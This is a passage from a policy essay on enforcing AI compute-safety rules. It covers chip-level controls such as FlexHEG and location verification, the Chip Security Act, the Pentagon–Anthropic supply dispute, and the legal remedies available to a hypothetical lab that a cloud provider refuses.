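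Limiting a chip's connections can restrict training without anyone having to recognize what work the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a finished model and send text to users, but it could not exchange training results efficiently with other groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to make sure nobody added faster cables. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit.

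A more flexible design, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put a second processor beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip, and could count FLOP, take snapshots for inspectors or block work that broke a rule. Some versions would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

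Ansari is more cautious and rates on-chip metering as still needing research because there are no working prototypes. Nobody has shown how much it would slow a chip to pass all its data through another processor. Chipmakers could adapt the H100's existing hardware counters at much lower cost. But those counters are for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software might be able to change them, so they would be better for monitoring a cooperative cloud provider than a hostile government.

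Commercial pressure is another obstacle. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that chipmakers rush products to market with too little security testing, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. They would prefer an open design that outside experts can inspect. If rival countries did not trust a single design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. They suggest this might raise the added cost from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

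Production would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose physically examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices past the factory's other checks, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. That may be enough to deter a scheme that needs thousands of chips, but the inspections offer much weaker protection against a thief who needs only one altered device to copy a valuable model out of the protected system.

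Ansari argues that these chips need not resist every attack as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. This goal is more realistic, but the evidence is useful only if inspectors can return to examine the chips.

### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

Nvidia opposes any feature that would let someone shut down its chips remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such "kill switches" and hidden access points would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let officials listen in. A researcher soon found a flaw that let users bypass that access, and the project failed.

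Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20, so even the prospect of such controls may have reduced Nvidia's sales.

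Reber's argument is strong against a universal off-switch, because one stolen key or malicious employee could halt data centers around the world. It is much weaker against a location check, which only makes the chip respond to a query. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to built-in location checks too, arguing that they could weaken the systems the chips power. Any added software can contain flaws, but Nvidia's willingness to offer customers its own location software suggests that it considers the risk manageable.

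Nvidia also has a financial reason to resist controls that might deter foreign buyers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned on November 23 (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week*, 2026). On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had followed the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

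### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's software might help satisfy the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification to restricted chips and required them to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026.

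A later text, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is more flexible. It would add the measure to the annual defense bill and give the Commerce Department a year to write a final rule. Exporters might be able to comply through on-site audits, attestations from a trusted American operator or location checks based on response time. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could recommend looser export limits for chips with the security features.

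The amendment does not direct Commerce to:

- require a kill switch, or a "geofencing" feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area;
- require physical changes to a chip for location verification;
- apply the requirements to foundries that only make other companies' designs;
- apply them to chips inside the United States.

Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

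The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, disputes this and told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, and Foster acknowledged that the company never put it in writing. Still, the demonstrations and Nvidia's own software make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for an honest data center, though the checks have not been tested against a skilled smuggler.

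A July article on Senator Jim Banks's website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said a package of changes to the Senate defense bill would include the Chip Security Act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). But the Chip Security Act had not become law by December 3, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) listed location trackers among the proposals Congress was still considering. The head of one advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of these proposals passing as high as 65 percent. The Chip Security Act, like the Remote Access Security Act, will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January.

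### From finding chips to checking what they compute

A lab in Iowa could train a dangerous model without safety tests even if all its chips accurately reported their location. The Chip Security Act would not require those reports, because it excludes chips in the United States, where much of the most advanced training takes place.

Location checks could still support a safety rule by making secret clusters harder to build. A developer that every cloud company had refused might otherwise build one with smuggled chips. But the checks would have to be very reliable. If a million chips were abroad and the system lost track of 2 percent of them, the missing 20,000 would be enough for the 145-day training run.

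Signed identities are more directly useful for counting chips. To rule out a hidden training run by adding up a data center's declared jobs, an inspector needs to know how many chips the data center has. A list of signed identities would provide that number and make machines harder to omit. Finding out what the chips were doing would still require workload classification or rerunning the declared jobs.

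A requirement for expiring licenses, built into the chips, would also apply to labs such as Google's and Meta's, which train in their own data centers and so are beyond the control of cloud companies. The issuer could withhold renewal until an evaluator had approved the latest checkpoint, much as a cloud provider could release compute in stages.

Refusing to renew such a license might shut down a lab's public services along with its training run, because a chip that cannot distinguish training from answering users' requests would stop doing both. The issuer could license separate groups of chips for each purpose, but would then need a way to detect training on the chips reserved for users. Google trains models on chips it designs itself, so someone else would have to hold the signing key for those chips.

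Foundries could help put these controls into new chips. A government could require them to make a data center chip only if its design contains an approved security block, much as they must now check transistor counts. This would go further than what Congress is considering, since the Chip Security Act does not regulate foundries or require hardware changes.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into enough of the world's chips. Even if the leading chipmakers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the controls would not be widespread until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would keep working without the controls unless someone retrofitted an external processor or removed the chips from use.

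## What rights a refused customer has

Tarn, the hypothetical lab that rented 100,000 chips, had to halt its training run because an outside evaluator would not approve a checkpoint. Suppose instead that the evaluator approves the checkpoint on day 58, but the cloud provider's own staff read the evidence, judge it inadequate and limit Tarn to 5,000 chips. Tarn disagrees with the provider. It has already paid $278 million and needs another 29 days of computing, worth $139 million, to finish the run.

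Tarn's options depend on why the provider acted.

| Basis for the refusal | Whom Tarn would sue | Main claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own policy | The provider | Breach of contract | The contract may permit the suspension |
| Informal pressure from officials | The officials or their agency | Violation of free speech, or action without legal authority | Proving that a threat caused the refusal |
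| A statute | The agency that enforces it | Denial of a fair hearing, or improper delegation of power | Courts often defer to the government on security |

### When the provider acts on its own policy

Tarn would argue that it had supplied every document the contract required and that the provider had no right to overrule the evaluator. If the contract let the provider suspend service whenever it found the evidence inadequate, Tarn could still accuse it of bad faith. American courts generally expect a company to use such discretion honestly. A provider that cited safety when it wanted to rent the chips to someone else at a higher price would probably be in breach. The bad-faith argument is much weaker if the contract lets either side leave for any reason.

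Tarn might lose the run even if it won in court. Courts usually award money instead of ordering one company to keep serving another, and standard cloud contracts typically exclude lost profits and limit damages to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, Tarn could recover at most the $278 million it had paid, even if the delay cost it far more.

Tarn could ask for a preliminary injunction, an order restoring service while the case continued. It would have to show, among other things, that it was likely to win and that money could not repair the harm later. The social network Parler tried this in January 2021, after Amazon Web Services suspended it over posts that encouraged violence. Parler said its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Eleven days after the suspension, a federal judge denied the injunction, largely because the contract also allowed Amazon to suspend service immediately.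 Parler found another host and returned within weeks, but a lab that needs 100,000 connected chips could not count on doing the same.

The Constitution would not help Tarn. Under the state action doctrine, constitutional rights such as free speech and a fair hearing generally bind governments, not companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman sued the electric company that had cut off her power, arguing that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first. The state regulated the company heavily and had approved its general rules for disconnecting customers, but the Supreme Court held that the decision to disconnect her was the company's own.

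There are a few exceptions, which the Court restated in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A court may treat a company as part of the government if it performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed, if the government compels its action, or if the two act jointly. Judging whether a product is safe would not meet the first test, since private laboratories have done it for more than a century. Tarn would therefore need evidence that officials were involved.

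### When officials lean on the provider

Suppose an official had called the provider on day 57 and said that a company needing export licenses should think carefully about serving Tarn. The law on this kind of pressure comes mostly from disputes about speech.

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One large distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission had created an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The publishers won even though the state had never threatened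 them directly.

The Court applied the same principle to financial services in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance that companies sold through the National Rifle Association. Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2024) reports that three insurance businesses, including Lloyd's, settled with the state, and Vullo and Governor Andrew Cuomo publicly urged insurers and banks to end their relationships with the NRA. The NRA also alleged that Vullo had privately offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

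A federal appeals court had treated all this as permissible government speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let the NRA's claim proceed. Justice Sotomayor wrote in the opinion that an official may criticize and persuade but may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression", as quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024).

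Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line is not always clear, but that officials may genuinely help a company comply with the law. An agency could therefore explain to cloud companies what an export rule requires. The call about Tarn looks more like a threat because it linked an unrelated license to the treatment of one customer.

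Tarn would still have three problems. The first is that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect expression, and an official worried about a dangerous virus might not care what Tarn had said. Tarn would have a much stronger claim if it had recently criticized the agency in public. Otherwise, it could argue that the official lacked legal authority to restrict its suppliers.

Causation is also hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' removal of their posts. The companies had their own reasons to moderate content, and the plaintiffs had not shown that official pressure caused the particular decisions that hurt them. Tarn's provider could likewise say that its staff already doubted the evidence. Officials can also influence companies without threatening them, as when bankers read a regulator's list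 of risky merchants during Operation Choke Point.

Finally, the official might not have to pay damages. In July 2025, after the NRA's case returned to the appeals court, the judges ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was illegal. An injunction against the agency would help Tarn more than damages, if a court granted it within 29 days.

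### The Pentagon's order to Anthropic's suppliers

In February 2026 the government publicly told Anthropic's suppliers to stop doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and allow every lawful use. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits.

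Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

Hegseth's words were broad enough to cover computing power, though he did not mention it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and supply Anthropic with compute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the ban could be disastrous for Anthropic, which had received billions of dollars from investors that also supplied the military. In a post quoted in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the ban "attempted corporate murder" and said Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

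The formal notice that followed on March 4 was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. Microsoft's lawyers and Google both read it as permitting non-defense work with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026) and *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). None of Microsoft, Google or Amazon is known to have withdrawn computing power from Anthropic.

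Other businesses were more nervous. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and several law firms suggested defense contractors might want to reconsider their dealings with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity and argued that the court should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant it. The court refused, partly because the department could enforce the ban quietly by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. The court also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

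Anthropic lost a parallel case about a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2 to 1 to uphold the department's decision to exclude Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk that a supplier, even a well-intentioned one, will change a product so that it refuses certain tasks. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

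Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed similar rulings that favored the executive branch.

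The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit allowed the department to control what goes into its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. It did not approve a ban on selling chips, cloud services or anything else to Anthropic for civilian use. A government that wanted suppliers to cut off a lab would still need a law covering civilian sales, unless the suppliers were frightened enough to act without one.

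Officials were evidently willing to threaten a lab's suppliers, and they did so to remove safety restrictions, the opposite of what supporters of compute rules intend. It is less certain that such a threat would work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had excellent lawyers and large investments in Anthropic, and they could read the formal notice narrowly. A small cloud company with one big military contract might have been more cautious.

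Tarn should also worry about how slowly courts act. Anthropic got its injunction in California 17 days after suing and 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. If its suppliers had obeyed him literally, it could have lost most of its compute for nearly a month. In Washington it got no temporary relief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit as weighing the department's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

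### When a statute requires the refusal

If a federal law required the provider to refuse Tarn, the refusal would count as the government's act, and Tarn could demand due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process.

A lab probably has no constitutional right to rent chips. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had a protected interest because the government had both damaged its reputation and taken away its legal right to compete for federal work. Tarn could make a similar argument if an agency publicly labeled it unsafe and barred providers from serving it.

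To decide what procedure is due, courts weigh three things from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- the customer's interest, which for Tarn includes about $4.6 million a day for 95,000 idle chips if it still has to pay for them;
- the chance of a mistake, and how far a better procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of that procedure.

Officials who judge unfamiliar technology run a considerable risk of making a mistake. The Pentagon based its case against Anthropic on a four-page memo, which raised the possibility that Anthropic would disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic could not do that once the model was installed on the department's systems, and the government later stopped arguing that it could. Given a chance to reply, Anthropic would have cleared this up before the designation.

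Unless there is a real emergency, the government normally has to notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing before acting. The D.C. Circuit confirmed this in August 2026 in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. But a month later the same court accepted that the Pentagon could hear from Anthropic after acting, because it needed to move quickly. In Tarn's case, the agency would have a decent argument for urgency on day 86, with one day of training left, but a poor one on day 58.

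A law that only permitted a provider to refuse Tarn would leave Tarn worse off than one that required the refusal. Pennsylvania let private insurers withhold payment for disputed medical treatment while a reviewer examined the claim. The Supreme Court held in *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999) that an insurer's choice to withhold payment was a private one, so patients had no constitutional claim over it. If a statute let a provider refuse Tarn and protected the provider from lawsuits when it acted in good faith, Tarn might have nobody to sue.

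### Handing the decision to a private company

If Congress instead told providers to judge the evidence themselves and made their judgments binding, Tarn could argue that Congress had given public power to a private firm. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* explains that the law at issue let a majority of a region's coal producers make rules for the rest, including minimum wages. A separate provision covered working hours. The Supreme Court struck this arrangement down, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers had power over their own competitors.

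Private firms can still help regulators if the government makes the decisions. In 1940, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission made the decisions. In June 2025, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* concerned a private company that calculates how much phone companies should pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The Court found no improper delegation, by a vote of 6 to 3, because the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research*.

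A case from the securities industry is closer to Tarn's. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government agency reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that expelling Alpine without that review was probably unconstitutional, and blocked the expulsion until the Securities and Exchange Commission could review it.

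On these precedents, a statute could safely require a provider to check Tarn's name against an official list, or to confirm that an approved evaluator had signed. It could probably also let a provider decide whom to serve on its own machines, since companies mostly have that freedom already. The constitutional problem would become serious if one provider's judgment barred Tarn from every other provider's data centers, especially if that provider owned a competing lab, as Google and SpaceX do. The simplest remedy would be to make the judgment a recommendation and have an agency decide before the wider ban took effect.

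### When rival providers refuse together

A provider acting alone can usually choose its customers, even if it is very large. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can recover three times their losses.

The gas industry once imposed a condition very similar to a joint safety condition for compute. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners twice failed to get the seal, and gas utilities refused to supply gas for its burners. It claimed that the tests were not objective and that competitors who belonged to the association had influenced them. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, amounted to an illegal boycott. Radiant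 Burners needed the seal because the utilities controlled the gas supply, much as Tarn would need to meet the safety condition because the big cloud companies control the chips.

A safety motive is not a reliable defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 a society of professional engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because cheap engineering could lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense and said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

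But joint standards are not automatically illegal. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have condemned a boycott without further inquiry mainly when its members have market power or control something that others need to compete. Otherwise they weigh its benefits against its harms. Some arrangements for compute would therefore be much safer than others:

| What the providers do | Legal risk |
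|---|---|
| Each adopts the same public standard on its own | Low |
| They help an open, independent body write a standard, and each decides how to use it | Moderate, and lower if the tests are objective |
| They agree to refuse every lab that fails the standard | High, since five companies own 71 percent of AI compute |
| They agree to refuse one named lab | Very high, especially if a provider owns its rival |

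Congress could remove much of this risk with a law modeled on Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision, after the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust and breach of contract claims, unless they acted in order to break the antitrust laws. In 2020 the government used the provision to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

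If applied to compute, this kind of immunity could cover a provider's refusal of any lab that failed to meet published conditions, but it should not cover private discussions about which labs deserve to fail. Because the immunity would cancel some of Tarn's claims against the provider, Tarn would need another way to challenge a mistaken refusal.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, gives people and businesses ways to challenge an online company's decision to remove their content or close their accounts. Not all of these apply to cloud companies, because the Act counts cloud computing as "hosting" and its fuller procedures apply only to online platforms. These are hosts that also spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces.

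| Duty under the Act | Cloud hosting | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Describe restrictions in the terms of service and apply them fairly | Yes | Yes |
| Give specific reasons for restricting content or an account | Yes | Yes |
| Handle complaints through a free internal system | No | Yes, except small companies |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement | No | Yes, except small companies |

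Both individuals and business customers have these rights. If Tarn were in the EU, the provider might therefore owe it a statement giving the facts, the contract clause behind the suspension and the ways to appeal. But the duty to give reasons applies when a host acts because the customer's information is illegal or violates the host's terms. The provider could argue that it suspended Tarn for inadequate safety evidence, not for anything Tarn stored. Tarn might answer that the half-trained model was itself the forbidden information. It is hard to predict who would win, because the Act was written with posts and web pages in mind.

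Tarn would have no right under the Act to an internal appeal or an outside settlement body. Even if it did, the outside body could take up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in a very complex case, and its decision would not bind the provider. That is reasonable for a deleted video but useless for a training run with 29 days left. The written statement of reasons is the best part of the Act to borrow, because it would take the provider little effort and give Tarn something definite to correct or challenge in court.

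### Private power over a few large customers

Legal scholars worry about what happens when governments routinely rely on companies to punish other companies. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Rory Van Loo observes that the largest businesses already police others "by public mandate". Facebook monitors the privacy practices of app developers, Citibank audits call centers for deceptive sales methods, and Exxon reviews environmental standards on offshore oil platforms. Earlier scholarship mostly dealt with accountants, lawyers and certifiers, whose whole job is to serve or check other firms. Van Loo studies the conscription of firms at the center of the economy, a description that also fits hyperscalers.

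Van Loo calls such a company an "enforcer-firm". It takes on some of the duties of a public body, and he thinks this may change how businesses organize themselves. His warning about "an expansive area of unaccountable authority" applies only to badly designed systems.

According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, governments and private groups have long cooperated, and the scholar Louis Jaffe was praising this more than 80 years ago. But that history doesn't help a customer like Tarn. A public agency that cut Tarn off would have to explain its decision and defend it before a judge. If the provider cut Tarn off at the same agency's private request, Tarn would have a contract that caps damages, and it might never be able to prove its suspicion that the agency was involved. The objection is most convincing in this case. It is much weaker against a provider that checks a public list, because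 the agency that keeps the list remains answerable for it.

Supporters of compute rules reply that very few customers would face a refusal under a threshold as high as the one Egan and Heim proposed. A lab that can spend $417 million on one training run can afford lawyers, negotiate its contract in advance and speak to a senator. It is far better placed than a migrant whose bank closes her account. Anthropic quickly won an injunction in California, which supports this reply.

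The reply is weaker in two respects. It depends on the threshold staying high, since a university or startup with 800 chips would have neither the lawyers nor the bargaining power. It also leaves out the lab's own customers. If a provider cut off the chips that run a widely used model, a hospital or software company that relied on it could suddenly lose service, with no say in the dispute and probably no claim against the provider.

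Still, an agency that dealt with only a few dozen developers could give each one written reasons and a hearing within days, which no bank regulator could do for every closed account. Tarn could continue training during a five-day hearing that began on day 58. If it lost, the run would stop on day 63 with 24 days of work left.

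## Who should set the rules and who should apply them

Tarn can get a quick hearing from an agency only if the agency itself decided to cut it off. Legislators who want compute owners to help enforce safety requirements therefore have to settle who writes the requirements and who judges whether a lab has met them. The table compares five ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the provider must know | Who hears an appeal | Who pays | If the lab owns its data centers |
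|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider writes its own conditions | The provider | Enough to judge the lab's safety evidence | The provider, then a court under the contract | The provider and its customers | The company judges itself by its own rules |
| The industry writes a common standard | Each provider | Enough to apply the standard, or an assessor's verdict | An industry panel, if one exists | Member companies, and labs that need assessments | The company judges itself by rules it helped write |
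| A regulator writes the standard and providers judge compliance | Each provider | Enough to apply the standard | The regulator, if the law says so | Mostly the provider | The company judges itself unless inspectors step in |
| A regulator certifies labs and providers check the certificate | The regulator | Who the customer is, how much compute it uses and whether its certificate is valid | The regulator, then a court | Taxpayers, or labs through fees | The lab still needs a certificate, but no outside supplier checks it |
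| Providers keep records and a regulator does all enforcement | The regulator | Who the customer is and how much compute it uses | The regulator, then a court | Providers for the records, taxpayers for enforcement | The company keeps records on itself, so inspectors have to check them |

### When providers do the judging

A provider that writes its own conditions can act at once, without a new law. That is useful against an obviously dangerous customer, but a provider would lose too much money by applying strict conditions to OpenAI or Anthropic. Labs could also favor whichever supplier set the least demanding conditions.

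A common industry standard would set the same conditions for every lab, as the payment card standard does for merchants. The White House may encourage a version of this. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Clayton helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to carry out his September accord with AI companies. But the force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it presumably could not shield members from antitrust claims or compel anyone to join. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign the accord, and a standard without them would leave out three of the companies best able to refuse service to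 a lab.

If a regulator writes the standard and providers apply it, the public at least controls the conditions, and the regulator needs fewer experts. Bank regulation works roughly this way, and TD Bank showed how badly a company can apply the rules when being strict costs it money.

Having several providers judge labs also gives an unsafe lab more chances to be approved, and it may need only one approval. Suppose each of five providers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe lab, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single regulator with the same error rate. Real providers would read much the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would fall between the two.

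### The case for certificates

A certificate scheme resembles the AI version of the robocall register, but the regulator examines the lab itself, not only its filings. The provider only checks that a large customer has a valid certificate, so it does not need to hire biologists or see the lab's secrets.

Checking a register suits a company with a conflict of interest because it leaves almost nothing to interpret. Amazon could not read a weak safety case generously to protect its Anthropic shares, and an inspector could prove a violation by comparing Amazon's billing records with the register. A small cloud company that could never afford a safety team could do the same check. The lab would undergo one examination instead of five and would know where to appeal.

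Anthropic has proposed a similar role for government in testing models, based on that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Either an agency or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects would test the most capable models, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal covers deployment and gives cloud companies no part in enforcement. A cloud provider could still check a model's test result before supplying the chips to run it for users, much as an airline relies on an aircraft's certificate.

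The FAA's record also shows the main weakness of certificates, which is that when everyone relies on one certificate, nobody else is likely to catch the certifier's mistake. Airlines around the world flew the Boeing 737 MAX because the FAA had certified it. The agency had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

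A single certifier can also do more harm by wrongly refusing a safe lab. If five providers decided independently and each wrongly refused safe labs 20 percent of the time, all five would refuse a given safe lab only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2^5), compared with 20 percent for a single certifier with the same error rate. Quick appeals are therefore more important in a certificate scheme than in one where a lab can try another supplier.

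The regulator would also have to choose between certifying labs and certifying each training run. Certifying labs annually would be more practical, with separate approval only for runs much larger than any before. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was enough for about 200 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, if it was used for nothing else. In 2024, Belfield assumed that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of a frontier run only once or twice a year, which would mean at most 20 runs a year in total.

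### Whether a regulator is ready to certify labs

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models with the labs' voluntary cooperation. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Ten million dollars would pay for about two days of Tarn's training run, or for about 33 experts at an assumed $300,000 each, with nothing left for equipment.

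The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent institute took over temporarily. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its test reports.

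Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration was planning in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, critics worry that officials might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Favoritism may be the greater danger for a certifier. A federal court has already found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, and a center that answered to the White House could withhold a certificate for the same reason.

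Congress could give the center a firmer basis by establishing it in law and authorizing its funding. A House committee approved a bill to do both in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that a separate House draft implies a budget of about $100 million a year. It expects expert salaries and secure facilities for classified work to strain that budget more than computing for tests. Labs could also contribute through a fee. A fee of 1 percent of compute costs would raise about $4.2 million from Tarn's run, so 24 such runs would raise about $100 million.

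The law would also have to say what happens if the regulator is late. Under a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, the center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a lab could release its model if the center missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this check would be weakest when the center was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Under a certificate scheme, a late decision would hold the lab back, because a lab without a certificate gets no chips. A month's delay would cost Tarn about $144 million if its 100,000 chips sat idle, so the regulator would face intense pressure to approve labs it had not properly examined. A short extension of an existing certificate would be reasonable for a lab with a good record, but not for a new lab.

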